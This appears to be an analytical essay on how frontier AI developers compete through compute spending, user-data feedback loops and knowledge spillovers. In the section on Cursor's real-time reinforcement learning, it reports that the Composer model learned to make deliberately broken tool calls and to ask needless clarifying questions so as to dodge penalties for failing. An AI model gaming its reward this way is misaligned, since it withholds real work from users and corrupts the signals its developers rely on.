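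Anthropic's operating profit lasted one quarter. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which works out at almost 59 cents per dollar of revenue. Most of the increase in spending came from compute bought at short notice, which Anthropic says "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long-term contracts (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic would still have made an operating profit without $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. But the price it paid for extra compute shows a weakness in the loop. A company whose sales suddenly jump can't immediately turn the money into cheap compute, because suppliers have promised much of the capacity to others or haven't built it yet.

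Even Anthropic's revenue is small compared with its outside capital. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash, while investors and lenders supplied $110.8 billion. Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total and still holds $131 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so most of that money has not bought any compute yet. But the reserve makes Anthropic a credible buyer. By November it had committed to $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and few suppliers would sign contracts that large with a customer that had no savings.

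### A follower overtook the leader

In 2025 OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was almost certainly well behind it in compute. Anthropic still passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and by the third quarter it was spending on compute at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. This suggests that the flywheel doesn't mainly favor size, since OpenAI should otherwise have pulled further ahead.

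The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. But this accounting difference can hardly explain why Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times its level a year earlier, while OpenAI's was almost three times.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, credit Anthropic's rise to Claude Code, a coding agent that became generally available in May 2025. They write that OpenAI's rival product was crude by comparison and that OpenAI was also working on side projects such as web browsers. So revenue did lead to more compute and stronger models, but the cycle started from a better product rather than a bigger budget. It can help a follower overtake the leader as easily as it can extend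 an existing lead.

Anthropic, however, was a follower with rich backers. MiniMax and Zhipu, which Anthropic outspent more than tenfold on compute, are in a much weaker position. China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Epoch AI judges that more efficient methods probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. It also guesses that the overall compute gap had not changed much by April 2026. If so, the flywheel has helped keep these developers behind but has not yet widened the gap much. American limits on chip sales to China also contribute to the gap, so money explains only part of it.

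### How revenue drains away

To keep funding stronger models from revenue, a developer must earn back what it spent on research before something better or cheaper replaces its current model, and it has little time to do so. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a frontier model every 51 days on average since late 2025, compared with every 213 days in the years up to 2024. On the benchmarks they selected, open-weight models took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

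Suppose a model cost $6 billion to research and earns $1 billion a month more than it costs to serve. It recovers the research cost in six months. If a rival matches it after four months and competition halves the margin, recovery takes eight months, and by then the developer's next model may have replaced it. Much of the research carries over to later models, but the developer has to keep paying for new research just to keep its customers.

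Benchmarks probably make a model's commercial life look shorter than it is. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, may score higher on their own tests. They attribute this partly to the products around the model, such as Claude Code, and partly to the benchmarks, which developers can train for. A company can therefore keep some pricing power for a while after a rival matches its benchmark scores.

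Most customers have no obligation to stay, though. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, Kahn reports, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future service. As of the November filing, Anthropic's own spending commitments are more than 80 times as large, and it owes much of that money no matter how little its customers buy. If its third-quarter revenue had been a fifth lower and its costs the same, its operating loss would have been about $4 billion instead of $0.6 billion. To reduce this risk, the company offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

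Growth in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how fast customers respond to changes in model quality. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent, while OpenAI's rose from 18 percent to almost 50 percent. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slowdown largely to a temporary decline in the relative quality of its models, since users disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Other possible explanations include a seasonal dip in use and OpenAI's aggressive price cuts.

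Those price cuts have not yet hurt Anthropic much. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about $6 billion, so they reduced the increase by about a tenth.

Lower prices can raise a developer's surplus if customers use much more. Suppose a service sells for $10 and costs $2 to run. If the price halves and usage triples, revenue rises from $10 to $15 and the surplus from $8 to $9. If usage only doubles, revenue stays at $10 but the surplus falls to $6, because running costs double to $4. Demand has been growing fast enough to raise total spending on compute even as its unit cost falls, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models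 read and write, is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold. Developers have little need to cut prices to cost while customers want more than the industry can serve, but the same shortage raises what developers pay for compute.

### Followers that can do without revenue

A developer doesn't need customers if it has another source of funding. Google, Meta and xAI have all kept competing by spending money that did not come from their AI models.

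Google DeepMind belongs to one of the richest companies in the world. According to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies that held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June 2026. Anthropic had to raise its reserve from investors, while Google earns most of its money from advertising and can keep funding DeepMind when AI sales are weak. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had the computing power of 1 million to 2.5 million H100 chips in 2025. The range is wide because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and the customers who rent them.

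Google also profits when Anthropic does well. According to Parekh, Anthropic has committed about $115 billion to Google's cloud service and about $161 billion to leases of systems built on Google's chips. So when Anthropic spends its revenue on compute, part of the money goes to one of its main competitors, which can use it to develop its own models.

Meta's advertising business likewise pays for its AI research. Epoch AI counts Meta's lab among the five at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025, though it is unsure how many of Meta's chips the lab can use. Despite this funding, Meta did not produce the best models. Cloutier and colleagues describe Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as a setback that ended the momentum of open models in 2025. Meta then spent heavily on hiring for a new lab, and in April 2026 Epoch AI was still waiting to see the results.

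xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is now part of the rocket company SpaceX and goes by the name SpaceXAI. It built some of the largest data centres in the industry within a few years, with far less revenue than OpenAI. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that its Grok 3 and Grok 4 models were probably inefficient for their size. Anthropic has since agreed to buy compute from SpaceXAI. Some of the capacity that a follower built with investors' money will therefore serve a company that has more customers than chips.

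A developer can buy compute with a backer's money instead of revenue, but it still needs the skill to use that compute well. A rich backer guarantees a follower another attempt at catching up. This is a serious obstacle to a lasting lead, because the leader can't count on driving such a rival out of business by winning its customers. A government that cared more about strategic position than profit could support a developer in the same way.

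Backers do lose patience. Axios reported in April 2026 that demand for OpenAI's shares had fallen because investors preferred Anthropic's spending discipline. OpenAI still raised $122 billion, but the drop in demand suggests that investors respond to results, so capital is probably somewhat less equally available than the equal-capital case assumes. The size of these sums also limits who can provide them.

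### Whether scale leads to concentration

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra give the standard argument that the market for frontier models could become concentrated. Developing a model costs a great deal but serving one more customer costs little, so a company's average cost falls as it sells more. A general model also works in many markets, so its developer can spread the cost over all of them. Korinek and Vipra saw fierce competition when they wrote, but warned that these cost advantages could tip the market toward one or a few firms. They also worried about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, such as a model and the cloud computing it runs on.

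Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion on research and $0.50 to serve each million tokens. The leader sells 20 billion units of a million tokens, so its average cost per unit, including research, is $1.00. The follower sells 5 billion units, so its average cost is $2.50. If both charge $1.50 per unit, the leader makes $10 billion and the follower loses $5 billion. The leader can then put its profit into research that the follower can't afford.

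The result depends on both companies paying the same for research. If the follower can match the leader's quality for $2.5 billion, its average cost is also $1.00, and the leader's scale no longer provides a price advantage. A follower that copies may therefore survive with a small market share, but developing a better model than the leader's would cost it much more.

Rising research costs make it harder for new companies to enter the field. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and about 23 times as much in a single quarter of 2026. A newcomer would now need a very rich backer or have to settle for models some way behind the frontier.

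The counterargument is that competition passes most of the gains to customers rather than developers. When several companies sell models of similar quality, each has a reason to undercut the others as long as its price covers the cost of running the model. Prices then fall toward that cost, leaving little to pay for research. Open-weight models strengthen this effect because any company with chips can run one and sell access without paying to develop it. Fireworks, which hosts such models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume OpenAI handled at the end of March through its service for software developers.

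So far the evidence fits a market with a few very large competitors better than a monopoly or a market where nobody can earn a margin. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock compensation and the charity charges, was 15 percent in the third quarter of 2026, down from 19 percent in the second. OpenAI's was −109 percent. A company with a secure monopoly would not normally need to cut prices while losing money on that scale. But Anthropic charges several times what its models cost to serve, which it could not do if customers thought the cheaper alternatives were just as good. It spends most of the difference on the next model, largely because customers would leave if it stopped.

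## How users and their data may strengthen a leader

A company with many customers earns more and sees more of what people do with its models. Users rate answers, correct mistakes and reject code that doesn't work. In the usual account of the user-data flywheel, the company trains its models on records of this activity, and the improved models attract more users, who produce more records.

In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, the economists Hagiu and Wright argue that a loop like this usually doesn't give the largest company an unbeatable advantage, though many executives and investors assume it does. How much the loop protects a leader depends on who benefits from each user's data and how soon more data stops helping.

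### One user's data and everyone's

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) distinguish two kinds of learning from customer data. Within-user learning improves a product only for the customer who supplied the data. A Nest thermostat, for example, mostly learns the habits of one household. Across-user learning improves the product for everybody, as when Google Maps uses each driver's journey to predict traffic for all the others.

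User data can make an AI assistant more useful to one user or to all users. An assistant that remembers a user's projects and writing style becomes more useful to that user, while the underlying model stays the same. If the developer trains on many users' corrections, the model itself improves, and new customers benefit from the first day.

An assistant's memory discourages users from switching, because they would have to teach the next assistant from scratch. Suppose a leader's assistant is worth $30 a month to a typical user and a rival's is worth $35 at the same price. If a year of memory adds $8 a month to the value of the leader's assistant, existing users stay, but anyone choosing for the first time picks the rival. In a fast-growing market, a leader could keep every old customer and still lose its lead. Users can also copy much of an assistant's memory into a rival's product, because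 it is ordinary text.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, the winning company makes less profit from within-user learning than from across-user learning, all else equal. Customers foresee that they will depend on one supplier and that they would be better off if its rival stayed strong, so the winner has to charge them less. A leader is hardest to leave when it has both kinds of learning. Someone who expects to be tied to a product wants one that many others will use, because those users' data will keep improving it. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably has this advantage over Bing, even though switching between them is free.

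If two companies learn equally well from data and their products are otherwise equal, the one with more past customers wins every round, and more easily each time. But a follower that learns better can overtake it. In the model, a product's value to a customer is

value = s + f(N)

where *s* is what the product is worth without usage data, *N* is the number of past customers, and *f* is the value of what the company has learned from them. Suppose *s* is 60 for both companies. The leader's data adds 20 and can never add more than 25. The follower's data adds only 5 but could eventually add 40, because its algorithm is better. The follower is 15 points behind today and would end up 15 ahead. If it is patient enough, it can sell below cost until it has the customers it needs. It would need rich backers to do so, as Google's and Meta's AI labs have.

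A data lead can also fail if rivals copy the result without the data. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, contrast software features, which anyone can see and imitate, with improvements hidden inside a company, such as better ways of assigning calls in a call centre. Language models are in between, because rivals can't see the training records but can train on the model's answers.

### How a user's reaction gets into the model

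The simplest records are ratings. A chatbot may show a user two answers and ask which is better. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to score answers so that the difference in scores predicts the choice:

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the main model so that its answers score higher. Because the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated, the developer can train the main model on many more answers than people have rated.

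User ratings are an imperfect guide because people sometimes prefer a wrong answer. Real work often gives a better signal, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggested edit, whether the program passes its tests, and whether the new code is still there a week later.

Developers mostly train coding models on simulated tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They train Cursor's coding agent, Composer, directly on what users do.

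### What Cursor measured

Cursor first tried this on Tab, a feature that suggests code as a programmer types. In a post about the method, Cursor reports that it could release a new version and collect the data for the next training step in 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), because the model had mainly learned when a suggestion would be unwelcome.

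Cursor trains its Composer model by collecting billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turning their reactions into rewards. It adjusts the model, tests that the new version hasn't become worse, and releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In trials comparing versions on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and waiting time fell by 10.3 percent.

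These gains are useful but modest. They are also relative to an earlier version of Cursor's model, so they don't show how much a rival with a tenth of the users would have gained.

A larger user base probably speeds up the loop. Jackson and colleagues note that the signal is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. Measuring the result also takes data. If users had been keeping half of all edits, Cursor would need about 31,000 edits from each version to detect a 2.28 percent improvement reliably. A company with a million edits a day could finish that comparison in an hour and a half, while one with 10,000 a day would need six days. But a company with ten million a day would gain little more, because training and testing the next version take hours anyway.

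The training also works best on data from the version of the model that Cursor is updating, so older data is less useful. This kind of advantage depends on a steady flow of users, and a leader that loses them can't rely for long on the data it has stored. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) similarly finds that, in data markets generally, market power increasingly comes from control over future data and less from accumulated datasets.

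More data from users doesn't help if the rewards are wrong. Cursor originally threw out training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a faulty command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Engineers had to find and fix both problems.

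According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026), Cursor's Composer 2.5 started from Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.5 and ranked third on an index of coding agents. A company with many users can therefore combine their data with another developer's open-weight model. Usage data may help such companies compete with the frontier developers at least as much as it helps the leader extend its lead.

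### The evidence from search engines

Search engines have learned from their users for much longer than chatbots have. When someone clicks on a result, the engine records the click and uses it to rank results for later users with similar queries.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, ran an experiment in April 2020 with Cliqz, a small German search engine. They kept its algorithm fixed and varied how much of Cliqz's click data it could use, from 0.1 percent to all of it. Assessors then rated the results on a seven-point scale without knowing which search engine had produced them.

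For popular queries, quality levelled off once the algorithm had about 20 percent of Cliqz's data, and the results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still rising when the algorithm had all the data. Users typed each rare query only about once a week, but together these queries made up 74 percent of searches. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. The experiment couldn't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with more data, since Google's algorithm may also handle rare queries better.

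Other research that Klein and colleagues review also finds that data helps, usually with diminishing returns. A 2017 study by He and colleagues examined several hundred billion searches on two large engines. People clicked the top result more often when the engine had data on more past searches, but the gains shrank as the number grew. Lei, Chen and Sen experimented with a smaller Chinese search engine that used data from the market leader. When they cut off that data, the click rate on the smaller engine's search suggestions fell by 4.6 percent. Bajari and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in forecasting at Amazon, where longer histories made predictions more accurate, but by less and less. A newcomer can't quickly obtain years of history, but it can get most of the benefit without the whole record.

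### When a tenfold lead in users matters

A simple learning curve shows why the same data lead can help a lot on some tasks and very little on others. Suppose a model's success rate on a type of task is n / (n + 100), where *n* is the number of useful records the developer has of that task. The leader has ten times as many users as the follower, and so ten times as many records of each type of task.

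| Type of task | Leader's records | Follower's records | Leader's success rate | Follower's success rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.9 |
| Occasional | 1,000 | 100 | 90.9% | 50.0% | 40.9 |
| Very rare | 10 | 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 8.1 |

On common tasks, the leader and the follower have both learned nearly everything they can from the data. The lead matters most on occasional tasks, where the follower has learned only half of what it could. On very rare tasks, even the leader has too little data to do well.

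If a tenth of all use is for occasional tasks and the rest is for common ones, the leader's overall advantage is about 5 points. If occasional tasks make up 74 percent of use, as rare queries did in the Cliqz study, the advantage is about 30 points.

Even the 0.9-point gap can matter, because the follower's model fails ten times as often. Few people would notice the difference in film recommendations, but an agent that has to get 100 steps right in a row would succeed about 90 percent of the time with the leader's model and 37 percent with the follower's. Hagiu and Wright make the same point about systems that help drivers avoid collisions. Going from 90 to 99.99 percent accuracy takes far more data than reaching 90 percent, and it is worth far more because the remaining errors can kill people.

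Language models depend less on usage data than the curve implies. They learn from a huge amount of text before anyone uses them, so they can often do a task for which the developer has no usage records. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, *s* is large compared with *f*. When nobody has searched for something before, a search engine can use clicks from similar queries, but it has much less to draw on than a language model does.

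### What the Google case found

A data lead may also last because the leader has bought access to users. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Amit Mehta (2025) recounts how Google paid phone makers, browser developers and mobile carriers billions of dollars to make it their default search engine. About half of all American queries went through the search boxes these contracts covered. Google used the resulting data at every stage of search, from crawling the web to ranking the results, while its rivals "were starved of scale". Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* reproduces the court's account of a feedback loop in which more data improves search and attracts users, users attract advertisers, and the advertisers' money pays for more default placements, which bring in more data.

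Mehta found that the exclusive contracts had contributed significantly to Google's continued monopoly but were not its only cause, since Google had also hired skilled engineers and built the best search engine. Still, Google would have had much less reason to pay for the contracts if its data alone could have kept its users. The case is therefore good evidence that data and exclusive contracts can reinforce each other, but weaker evidence that data can protect a leader by itself.

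The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, including companies that make AI chatbots. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) lets these competitors use the data to improve their products but generally not resell it, and names OpenAI among the companies that should have no trouble keeping their access. Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

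If the order survives, it will erode the leader's data advantage by legally requiring the leader to share data with followers. Hagiu and Wright warn that this can leave customers worse off in some cases, because a follower that expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to win users now with low prices.

### Data without users

Developers can generate much of their training data instead of collecting it from users. Cursor has plenty of users, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2, mainly to give the model harder problems. One such task might tell the model to delete a feature from an application and clean up whatever is left. A follower can do the same without any users, though it still has to guess how real people would react to the result.

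Developers also pay programmers, doctors and other experts to write problems and grade answers. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2025) argues that developers can buy training data or use what is openly available, so data doesn't currently keep new companies out of generative AI. This argument is convincing for general training data but less so for records of how people respond to a particular product. Hagiu and Wright give the example of x.ai, a start-up whose AI agent arranged meetings by email. Its founder said that Google, despite owning Gmail and Google Calendar, had no data on how people negotiate with such an agent. But Google could have collected some by launching its own agent, so even this kind of data protects a company only until a rival has enough users.

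Many business customers forbid developers to train on their code and documents. Suppose a leader's models get ten times as much use as a follower's, but 80 percent of that use comes from customers like these. If the follower can train on everything its users do, the leader has only twice as much usable data. The customers who pay the most may therefore add little to the leader's training data, though their payments still help it buy compute.

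OpenAI's large lead in users did not put its models out of competitors' reach by 2025. Judge Mehta cites OpenAI's own estimate that it had about 85 percent of the American market in December 2024, compared with 7 percent for Google's Gemini and 3 percent for Anthropic's Claude. Google estimated the following March that ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini 140 million. Mehta still found the industry "highly competitive", with companies constantly vying for the lead in quality, and Anthropic later overtook OpenAI in revenue. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed in the spring of 2025, even though Meta's assistant was handling over 200 million queries a day, more than Gemini.

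The amount of data on each kind of work may matter more than total queries, though. A billion conversations about recipes and homework contain little about how to repair a large program. Even with far fewer users overall, Anthropic could have had more useful coding data than OpenAI, at least from customers who allowed training on it. If so, each kind of work has its own data flywheel, and a company can lead in one while trailing in most others. A lead in coding would be especially valuable, because coding is the part of AI research where models already help the most.

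## How ideas, people and falling costs carry a lead to followers

Revenue, user data and automated research can all help a leader move faster, but followers can use much of what the leader discovers without paying for the original research. Economists call this a spillover, and it makes up much of the diffusion rate, *d*, in the gap rule. Training also gets cheaper every year, so poorer developers can eventually afford a capability that only the richest can afford today.

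### How knowledge gets out

Ideas reach followers most openly through published papers, such as the one in which Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Companies now publish much less. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2023 it disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

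Many Chinese developers still release their models' parameters along with detailed technical reports, according to Brookings, and their rivals learn from these too. Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), for example, has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the compute and memory a model needs. An open-weight release gives away more than a paper does, because it includes the finished model, and the developer can't take it back. The parameters don't show which experiments failed, though, so a rival still has a lot to work out to build the next model.

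Researchers who change employers can bring some of that missing knowledge with them. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that this had become the main way efficiency improvements spread. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the much smaller French company Mistral AI. The flow to China is probably weaker. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic but $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, Epoch AI reports, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay there.

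Researchers at different companies also gossip, and it is hard to tell how much this gives away.

Once one company shows that something is possible, its rivals know it is worth trying, even if nobody leaks any details. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. Suppose ten approaches look equally promising, only one works, and each costs $20 million to test. A company that tests them in random order will spend $110 million on average to find the right one, while a rival that knows which approach worked will spend $20 million.

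### How academics reproduced AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind announced it on 30 November 2020 (*AlphaFold*, 2020), after it had easily won CASP14, a competition to predict protein shapes that aren't yet public. According to GeekWire, DeepMind didn't release the details at the time.

DeepMind did present its general approach at the competition's conference. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five ideas from that presentation. For example, AlphaFold 2 worked directly from the aligned sequences of related proteins, and it passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances within the protein. Outsiders still didn't know the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained the model.

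Baek's team, at the University of Washington, tried many ways of combining the five ideas. Their best system, RoseTTAFold, added a third track that worked on the three-dimensional shape alongside the other two. They posted a preprint in June 2021, and *Science* published the paper on 15 July, seven and a half months after DeepMind's announcement. DeepMind's paper came out the same day, so the team had done the work without it.

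RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, the system it copied. On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent and AlphaFold 2 about 90 percent on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, according to Epoch AI's reading of a published chart. RoseTTAFold probably used about half as much training compute, and Baek and colleagues think limited computer memory may explain part of the difference in accuracy. The RoseTTAFold team was also unusually well placed to copy AlphaFold 2, because its laboratory had come second at CASP14. A less experienced group might have learned much less from the same presentation.

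Over 140 research teams downloaded RoseTTAFold soon after its release, according to UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*.

After DeepMind published its method, outsiders could copy it more closely. *OpenProteinSet* reports that OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2, scored 73.8 on 90 later test cases, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2. However, OpenFold's developers used AlphaFold 2 to generate some of the training data.

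AlphaFold 3, which also handles drugs and other molecules, shows the same pattern. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* finds that AlphaFold 3 still generally beats two open imitations, Boltz-1 and Chai-1, at predicting how immune proteins bind to their targets. But *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* reports that a newer imitation, Boltz-2, has overtaken it on some tasks, including ones involving antibodies.

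### How rivals followed o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model's answers improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It didn't publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, with open weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations and that training o1 took about ten times as many. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the additional training took relatively little computation.

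If the compute needed for a given capability was falling tenfold a year, which is a fairly high estimate, four months of progress would account for only a little more than a twofold saving. The rest could come from DeepSeek's own efficiency, or OpenAI may have trained o1 well before releasing it, or the estimate for o1 may be too high. Neither figure includes the experiments before the final training run, so DeepSeek spent much more on R1 than the cost of that run's compute.

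Other companies may have copied the idea even faster. Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, so if the rumour is true, reproducing the technique took far less time than turning it into a product. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its lead over rivals was probably longer than the gap between release dates.

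### Why old capabilities get cheaper

Algorithmic progress lowers costs for followers even if they never learn a particular secret. If better algorithms or cleaner data halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, a developer can get as far on the same budget as it previously could with twice the compute. Researchers call this a doubling of *effective compute*.

Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress precisely. Epoch AI found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold reduction a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates of three- to fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. More recent estimates are often higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a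 best guess of tenfold a year and a plausible range of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability, and estimates that the reduction might be 60-fold a year.

Few developers disclose their training compute, so these estimates rest on small samples and strong assumptions. One critic has argued that an estimate by one of Epoch AI's researchers could be nine times too high. Much of the progress may come from better training data instead of better algorithms.

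Machine-learning chips are improving too, and Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that performance per dollar doubles about every two years. As an example of the combined effect, they report that training a model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two results of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford any given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the same budget. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

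Suppose the leader spends $1 billion a year on training, the follower spends $100 million, and the cost of any given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The table shows the cost of matching the leader's first model and the value of each budget in year 0 prices.

| Year | Cost of matching the leader's first model | Leader's budget at year-0 prices | Follower's budget at year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
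| 0 | $1,000 million | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 2 | $111 million | $9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 3 | $37 million | $27 billion | $2.7 billion |

The follower can afford to match the leader's first model after about 2.1 years. By then, the leader's $1 billion buys as much as $10 billion did at the start, so the leader is still ten times ahead in effective compute. The follower reaches each level about 2.1 years after the leader.

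The lag in years is the logarithm of the compute gap divided by the logarithm of the annual fall in cost. For a tenfold gap, the lag is one year if costs fall tenfold a year, and less than seven months if they fall 60-fold. On some benchmarks, open-weight models matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in under five months. If their developers had only a tenth of Anthropic's compute, either costs must have been falling much faster than threefold a year or the developers had other help, such as learning from the leaders' outputs.

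The example also assumes that budgets stay fixed. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the leader quadruples its spending each year and the follower's stays the same, the tenfold gap becomes 40-fold after a year and 160-fold after two. If both quadruple their spending, the gap stays tenfold but the lag drops to 11 months, because the follower's growing budget lets it reach the leader's earlier position sooner. A short lag can therefore mean that the follower's investors have kept up with the leader's rather than that the follower has become better at copying.

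Real models fit this picture fairly well. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, but better methods mattered much more below it. The compute that major developers needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell about 50-fold in roughly two years. However, the best model in the sample, GPT-4.5, was not a reasoning model, so the study gives little evidence about the large gain in efficiency that began with o1.

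### When a constant compute gap stops mattering

A tenfold compute advantage matters little if the follower's model already does everything its users need. Programs could identify handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so almost no improvement is left to make on that task. Pilz and colleagues call such a limit a performance ceiling. As the leader approaches it, the performance effect weakens and followers catch up.

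*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns to compute will bring low-budget models close to the best ones, even if the richest companies keep increasing their budgets exponentially faster. A follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that this depends on the measure of capability. On any measure with a maximum, such as a test score, the gap eventually shrinks to zero. On a measure with no maximum, it generally closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log(compute)), which is extremely slow.

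A lead can shrink by one measure and stay the same by another. Fogelson and colleagues roughly estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would make about 1.4 times as many errors as the leader. When the leader's model fails 10 percent of the time, the follower's fails 14 percent of the time, a gap of 4 percentage points. When the leader's fails 1 percent of the time, the gap is less than half a point, but the ratio of their error rates is the same.

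Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct, so the choice of model will matter less and less to that engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest task the AI can finish reliably, and will keep benefiting from the leader's extra compute. A small advantage can also be worth a lot when the aim is to beat an opponent, as in financial trading or a court case.

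### Why copying may not make up for a tenfold gap

Spillovers narrow a gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. If both adopt a technique that makes training twice as efficient, a tenfold compute gap is still tenfold. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis of developers with little compute depends on this point, because knowledge flows in both directions. Large companies read academic papers, study open models, and hire researchers from universities and smaller rivals. In the gap rule, *d* is therefore the follower's gain minus what the leader learns from followers.

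Copying also takes time. Even if a follower understood a new model completely on the day of its release, it might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. In practice, the follower also has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much of their compute for experiments, and they wouldn't need to use so much if they could copy the answers.

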